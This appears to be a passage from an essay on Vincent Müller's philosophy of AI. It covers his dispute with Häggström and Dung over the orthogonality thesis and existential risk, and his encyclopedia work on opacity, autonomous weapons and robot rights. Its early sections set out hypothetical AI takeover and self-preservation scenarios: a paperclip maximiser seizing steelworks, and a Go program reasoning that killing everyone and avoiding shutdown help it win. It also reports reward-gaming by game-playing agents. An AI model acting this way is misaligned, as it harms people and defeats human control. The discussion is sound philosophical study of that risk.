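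In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. Bostrom says so himself, and the idea is standard in AI, where researchers usually describe a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. The agent multiplies the value, or utility, of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

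It then takes the action with the highest total. Greater intelligence means better plans and better estimates of probability. The utilities are simply given, so the goal can be anything.

The singularity claim seems to need more than this. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". People can think about their goals and give up those they decide are not worth pursuing, so something that surpassed people in virtually every domain should be able to do that too. Müller and Cannon call this wider ability general intelligence. They think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each, but then the conclusion doesn't follow.

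### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it can either run its factory and make a million paperclips for certain, or try to seize the world's steelworks, with a 10% chance of making a billion paperclips and a 90% chance of making none. If each paperclip counts as one unit of utility, the first plan has an expected utility of 1 million and the second has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 billion = 100 million, so the machine tries to seize the steelworks. It never assesses whether paperclips are worth having, because its engineers set the goal in advance.

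Müller and Cannon ask how such a machine came to consider steelworks at all. Existing programs play Go far better than any human, but they are harmless because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, the paperclip machine has to recognise that steelworks, power stations and human resistance are relevant to its task. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame". People often do this, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and lets the child win.

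If the machine can widen its frame that far, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it should stop just before asking whether paperclips matter. They make the same point with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Believers in the standard argument expect the program to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon to expect this but not expect the program to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go.

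In their view, the argument still fails if it uses one sense of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the machine can reconsider its goal, so the orthogonality thesis looks false. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the thesis can stand, but the machine may never get out of the factory, which puts the singularity claim in doubt.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. The first is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. They reply that people who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor defended this view, and that it would make it impossible to argue that human extinction is bad. The second is to say that the machine might see that its goal is wrong and not care. Philosophers have argued since Hume and Kant about whether moral insight is itself motivating, and Müller and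 Cannon think this repair would need a substantial defence.

They accept that purely instrumental AI could do enormous damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people design it badly or misuse it. But they argue that this danger doesn't come from superintelligence or a singularity, so controlling it is a different problem. They add that they "could well be wrong somewhere" and that the stakes justify further research.

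### Replies from Häggström and Dung

Two months after the paper came out, Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology who had commented on a draft, replied with *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that seizes steelworks to make paperclips needs engineering, planning and persuasion. A good grasp of ethics also helps, since a machine that understands what people find outrageous can predict when they will resist. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

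He agrees that a superintelligent machine could examine its final goal. But if a paperclip maximizer considered preserving ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would yield. Switching to ecosystems would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. An exception would arise if a still more powerful machine promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first machine changed its goal, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise. The first machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

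This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is arbitrary. The paperclip machine can have any thought a person can have, including the thought that killing is wrong by human standards, but it has no reason to act on that thought.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which changed its goal for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. He also says he would be wrong if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them made it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but can't rule it out. Even if it were true, it would lower the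 risk to humanity without removing it. If pleasure were the only objective good, for example, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

Leonard Dung, from Müller's research centre in Erlangen, also defends orthogonality in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He points out that Bostrom's thesis is about goals and leaves open how good a machine is at moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers and still have no motive to follow them. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being moved to avoid it. Dung replies that if they are right, it "is not comforting" that a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone was not making a sincere moral judgement.

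The best evidence for Müller and Cannon is that people do change their goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This is hard to test, because a critic can redescribe any change of goal as a new means to some deeper goal. Dung's stronger reply is that human motives may be a poor guide to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers train many systems this way. They choose a reward, and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Such systems can become extremely good at maximising pointless rewards, and some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use an arbitrary reward to train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

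### Müller's answers

Müller replied to critics on the forum LessWrong, where Cannon had posted a summary of the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* Under the name VCM, he wrote that purely instrumental intelligence "would be very limited". He thought that a machine would need fairly high generality to threaten humanity, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality. Häggström and Dung have the stronger case on this central disagreement. Müller gives a reason to think that a dangerous machine could examine its goals, but both of them accept that it could, and he doesn't explain why examining a goal should lead the machine to change it.

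One reader objected that most people who worry about AI think it *could* escape human control, whereas in the first premise it *would*. Müller agreed that the stronger claim was perhaps unnecessary. Asked whether reflection would lead machines to anything like human morality, he said only that he and Cannon assumed the results would not be random. Another reader pointed out that this isn't enough for safety, because machines might consistently arrive at goals that are terrible for people. Müller replied that he and Cannon were only testing the best argument for the risk, not trying to show that there was none.

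Müller and Cannon gave a stronger answer in the same discussion. They wrote that people who picture AI as purely instrumental intelligence need to explain how that applies to the machines engineers are actually building. Häggström shows what a machine with a single fixed final goal would do, but not that real systems will have one.

### Müller's present position

In *Short-Term or Long-Term AI Ethics?* (2026), Müller considers how much attention the long-term risk should get. He argues that nobody has to choose between the problems AI causes now and those it may cause later, because any rational agent considers both. He thinks the choice would be forced only in an "ethical singularity", where the long-term future is ethically very different from the present and people accept "fanaticism", the view that an enormous gain or loss outweighs everything else even when it is very improbable. He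 finds little to support either condition and recommends a return to the "normal balance" of expected utility.

Fanaticism is harder to avoid than this suggests, because expected utility can lead to it. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10<sup>20</sup> future lives amounts to an expected loss of 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. To use expected utility without fanaticism, one has to limit how much value an outcome can have or give very small probabilities less weight. Müller's 3% example doesn't raise this problem, because 3% is not a tiny probability.

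Section 2.8 of the revised Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* covers superintelligence and existential risk. Müller mentions his own paper with Cannon in half a sentence and cites Dung's defence of orthogonality in the other half. He now describes the paper's target as a clash between the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, rather than the clash with the singularity claim described in 2021. This leads more directly to his best question, which is how a machine can be flexible enough to discover new sub-goals and yet never question its final goal. He ends the section by saying that even philosophers who see compelling reasons to reject the arguments for existential risk "should acknowledge that they might be wrong", and that the discussion can be worthwhile even if the probability is very low.

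## The encyclopedia entry on the ethics of AI and robotics

Müller's most comprehensive work on AI ethics is his entry "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy published in 2020 and replaced with a revised version in 2026. The entry mostly reports other people's arguments, but Müller argues for his own positions on opacity, autonomous weapons and the moral status of robots in separate papers.

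### The 2020 entry

In 2020 AI ethics was a young field with no authoritative overview, so Müller had to propose his own structure for it. He started with AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and covered privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, relationships between humans and robots, employment, and autonomous cars and weapons. He then turned to AI systems as subjects, which might need an ethics of their own and might one day have duties or rights. He ended with the singularity, which he treated separately in an October 2019 draft of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry because it concerns both how people should use AI and how AI should behave.

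He also thought that such an article should "deflate the non-issues". Journalists, for example, had written a lot about whether a driverless car should run over one person to avoid hitting five. Philosophers invented these "trolley problems" to test moral theories. In them, the driver has only a few options and knows exactly what each will lead to. Müller doubted that a car would ever be in that position. Cars do have to decide when to overtake and how much distance to keep, but traffic law already covers most of that. He was fairly relaxed about care robots too, because existing ones mostly did things like lift patients or help them eat. The danger, if there was one, was that patients would have fewer human carers.

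He took bias more seriously. In early 2017 Amazon dropped a recruitment system that discriminated against women, presumably because it had learned from records of the company's past discrimination. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was right 65% of the time, about as often as a group of people picked at random. It also wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than other defendants.

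Müller was sceptical about machines as moral subjects. Engineers can give a robot ethical rules, but somebody else can easily replace them with unethical ones. He suspected that no existing machine was a moral agent in the full sense, one that could reflect on its choices and justify them as an adult can.

### The 2026 revision

Müller admits in the revised version that his selection of topics is prone to error, but he thinks the 2020 order has held up, and he mostly kept it. The main changes concern policy and society. In 2020 he discussed policy under each topic and reported that governments had produced very little of it, whereas in the revision he gives policy its own section.

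Another new section covers society, politics, economics and the environment. The 2020 entry covered some of this under employment, where Müller gave three reasons why free markets would probably distribute the wealth from AI unjustly: the industry was largely unregulated, its markets tended towards monopoly, and its assets were mostly intangible, which made multinational companies hard to control. The entry had only one paragraph on the waste and energy use of AI systems, compared with three on sex robots. The new section partly corrects this imbalance. It also gives a place to problems that no single application causes, since training a model takes the same electricity whether the model is later used to write advertisements or diagnose cancer.

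Both proponents and critics of the idea of superintelligence could object to how the 2020 entry treated it. Müller gave it one of the longest sections, but remarked on its "clear religious undertones" and wrote that its proponents had not investigated their main assumptions in detail. He defended including it with the argument he had used in his editorials on AI risk. The 2026 bibliography includes recent work from both sides, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and David Thorstad's article "Against the Singularity Hypothesis".

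### What counts as an ethical problem

In the 2020 version, Müller counts a problem as part of AI ethics only if "we do not readily know what the right thing to do is". Theft with the help of AI does not qualify, because everyone knows that theft is wrong and the difficulty is catching the thief. One question that qualifies is whether a hospital may let a program decide who gets a donor organ. In the 2019 draft, Müller wrote that people might not know what is right because they are unsure which factors matter or because their values conflict.

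In the revision he also argues against treating AI ethics entirely as a matter of risk. Someone who calculates a risk has already decided which outcomes are bad and only needs to know how likely they are. That leaves out whether an act can be wrong even if it turns out well. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, gives the example of internet companies that offer free services in return for personal data. He grants a small chance that this leaves people better off overall than if they controlled their data themselves, but he still objects because it involves deception and ignores the right to privacy.

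He similarly separates technical alignment from ethics. Getting a system to do what its developers want is a technical problem, but a perfectly aligned system could still serve a dictator, so whether the developers want the right thing remains an ethical question.

The two are hard to separate in practice, because engineers can't train a system to do what people want without deciding whose wishes count and what happens when they conflict. The revised entry's bibliography includes an article by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), which argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role rather than people's preferences. This is both an ethical claim and a claim about what alignment researchers should build.

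Müller's test would also exclude a good part of his own entry. He wrote in 2020 that the big technology companies seemed to collect data mainly through deception, addiction and manipulation, and he called the result "arguably a scandal". He seemed to have no doubt that this was wrong. The difficulty he described was enforcing the law against companies with the power to resist it. If he had applied the test strictly, he would have left such problems to lawyers and political scientists, and the entry would have been more focused but much less useful.

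### Opacity and the refused credit card

Opacity fits the test better, because it is not obvious how much of an explanation companies owe people. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a credit card and tells her only that the system has decided. Müller argues that if she asks why, she wants a justification for the decision, not just its cause, so that she can tell whether the bank used a fair criterion or held her nationality against her. People often can't fully justify their own decisions either, so he asks only for some justification, and for more when the stakes are high.

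He treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, since the same program can be clear to one person and opaque to another. Facchini and Termine report that most researchers on explainable AI instead regard opacity as a property of the system itself, which comes from its complexity. Müller's approach makes it easier to see that the applicant could face three different problems:

| Opacity | Who cannot know | The refused credit card | What would help |
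|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | The applicant | The bank knows, or could find out, that her income was too low, but does not tell her | A law that makes the bank tell her |
| Standard | The applicant and the bank's experts | The bank used a neural network, and nobody can say which patterns in her data led to the refusal | A simpler model, or better ways of explaining networks |
| Deep | Anyone, even with perfect expert knowledge | Nobody can say what else her data might reveal with future methods or in combination with other data | Not keeping data that identifies her |

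Standard opacity is the "black box" problem. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats large language models and all other systems that run on neural networks as opaque in practice and in principle. Users may therefore be unable to predict what such a system will do, and using it may be negligent if they can foresee the danger.

Deep opacity is about the information in the data, whatever program the bank uses. Analysts often find patterns that nobody was looking for. Hospitals monitor the heart activity, blood oxygen and other signs of premature babies, and used to discard almost all of the data. When researchers analysed it, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions that appeared before any symptoms. Until then, nobody could have told the parents that the data contained these signs. The applicant's spending records could also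 reveal something unexpected and less welcome, such as an illness or her political views. Removing her name might not protect her, because a single rare property can be enough to identify someone.

Müller concludes that deep opacity undermines informed consent. Consent is informed only if the person knows at least the main implications of agreeing. If nobody can know what the applicant's data will reveal, she can't give informed consent to its use, and the bank can't honestly guarantee her anonymity.

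This may be too strong. Patients consent to operations without knowing everything that could follow, and the applicant could consent to a purpose, such as one credit check, without knowing everything her data might show. EU data protection law forbids companies to use data for purposes incompatible with the original one or to keep it longer than necessary. But that protects her only as long as the bank obeys the law and nobody steals the data, so Müller's argument still applies to data that companies keep for years or pass on to others.

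One of the remedies he suggests also limits his claim. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can trace published results back to individuals. In one version, people toss a coin before they answer a yes-or-no question. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and the others answer at random. If 30% of people would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%

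A researcher who knows about the coin can work back from 40% to 30%, but can't be sure that any particular yes was true. No future method of analysis will change that, so deep opacity depends on how people collect data and can be avoided. Still, the coin can't help the credit card applicant, because the bank needs true information about her in particular.

Other writers use Müller's term more loosely. *Beyond Verification* (2025), a paper on auditing AI systems for privacy leaks, applies "deep opacity" to systems whose behaviour even experts can't predict, which sounds more like standard opacity. Müller partly invites this looser use. In his abstract he describes deep opacity as being unable to know what the system might do, and he explains only later that he means what the data might reveal.

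### Responsibility for autonomous weapons

Opacity also matters when people want to know who is to blame for something that went wrong. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. The programmers could not foresee what a machine that makes its own choices would do. The commander sent it out but did not choose its victims, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish a machine. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

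Most earlier defenders of autonomous weapons had argued from consequences, for example that robots would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers. Fewer war crimes overall would not answer Sparrow, who asks what armies owe to each person they might kill. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) therefore accept his starting point in just war theory. They argue that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. Suppose an army sends a robot instead of soldiers to clear a building. This may be fair if the civilians inside are in no more danger than before, but not if they now bear the risk that the soldiers escaped. Simpson and Müller think that some autonomous weapons will meet this standard, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

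Müller added in the 2020 entry that people don't normally assume that someone is responsible for every event. In many cases, though, someone will be. According to the Blog of the American Philosophical Association's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), which draws on Simpson and Müller to defend these weapons, the operator may be liable in some situations and a defence contractor in others. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers the more unusual possibility that the robots themselves could be responsible.

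Fair risk only partly answers Sparrow. If a robot kills a man's family by mistake, he might agree that the risk was fair beforehand and still want someone to answer for their deaths. Unpredictable weapons are a problem for Simpson and Müller too, because nobody can show that a weapon distributes risk fairly without knowing roughly how it will behave. But they also weaken Sparrow's argument, because an officer who knowingly uses a dangerously unpredictable weapon is negligent and so responsible for what it does. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggests, though it remains for weapons that work reliably and then fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus also finds that some of the usual objections fail to show a moral difference between autonomous weapons and established ones, but he still considers autonomous weapons problematic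 at present.

Müller went further in another 2016 paper, "Autonomous killer robots are probably good news", calling the main arguments for banning autonomous weapons unsound. He thought the weapons would probably reduce suffering, make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes, and not make war more likely.

Müller was more guarded in the encyclopedia. In 2020 he wrote that armies would probably use autonomous weapons more if the weapons were easier to use and nobody expected to be held responsible for the results. He thought the main threat might come from criminals and other non-state groups. He said only that it was not clear that the weapons would make prosecution harder, since they can keep digital records. In the 2026 version he writes that a "total ban now seems off the cards". This is a judgement about politics that a supporter of a ban could share.

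### The moral status of robots

In Müller's terms, an entity has moral status if it is a moral agent, which has responsibilities, or a moral patient, which others can wrong. An animal that feels pain but can't make justified choices is a patient and not an agent. On the standard view, a robot would have moral status if it had certain properties, above all sentience, but existing robots lack them. Müller (2021) defends this view in *Is it time for robot rights?* and concludes that robot rights are not an issue now. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records a growing number of publications in the 2010s that also argued against giving machines moral consideration.

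David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh think the standard view starts from the wrong question. On their "relational" view, moral status depends on how people relate to a robot, whatever the robot is like inside. Müller replies that he is fond of nice pencils and feels responsible for them. If that were enough to give a thing moral status, his pencils would have it, which is close to absurd. Requiring a whole society to share the feeling doesn't help. A society of pencil-worshippers could ask visitors to respect its customs, but the visitors would not have to conclude that pencils have moral status. If societies could confer moral status, they could also take it away, and nobody could then say that a society which denied it to red-haired women had made a mistake.

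Müller calls his versions of these arguments "nasty" reconstructions, and his opponents have some room to reply. Coeckelbergh asks what relations people want to have with robots, and he could say that some answers are better than others. But he would then have to explain why, and the obvious explanation returns to the standard view that some things can suffer and others can't.

John Danaher's position is harder to dismiss. He argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that people agree has moral status, they should give the robot the same status. Müller objects that behaviour is only evidence of moral status. An engineer could design a robot to walk and quack like a duck to fool people, and it would not have the moral status of a duck. That is true, but Danaher is asking what people should do when evidence is all they have, as it is with real ducks, whose minds nobody can observe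 directly. Müller makes a better point when he notes that Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour, which makes Danaher's theory look more like ordinary cognitive science. Counting brain activity also gives people a reason to treat ducks and robots differently, because a duck's brain is much more like a human brain than a robot's computer is.

Müller does think people's attachment to machines matters. He suggests it gives some things a "derived moral status", which would explain why it is wrong to smash a robot dog that a child loves. He also points out that real AI typically contains no individual that could have moral status. Chatbots have made this easier to see, because a single model can hold thousands of conversations at once and it is unclear whether the candidate for moral status would be the model, one copy of it or one conversation.

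*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues for AI rights without relying on the relational view. It starts from the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. A machine that matched humans in every relevant respect would therefore deserve the same consideration as a human. Müller could accept this because his conclusion is only about existing machines, but future machines could make that conclusion out of date.

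He gave that answer more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The revised entry lists a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, who checked AI systems against scientific theories of consciousness. They judged that no system at the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met their criteria. Their findings support Müller's view of the machines he was writing about, but they are much weaker support for the same view of today's systems, because scientists still disagree about which theory of consciousness is right.
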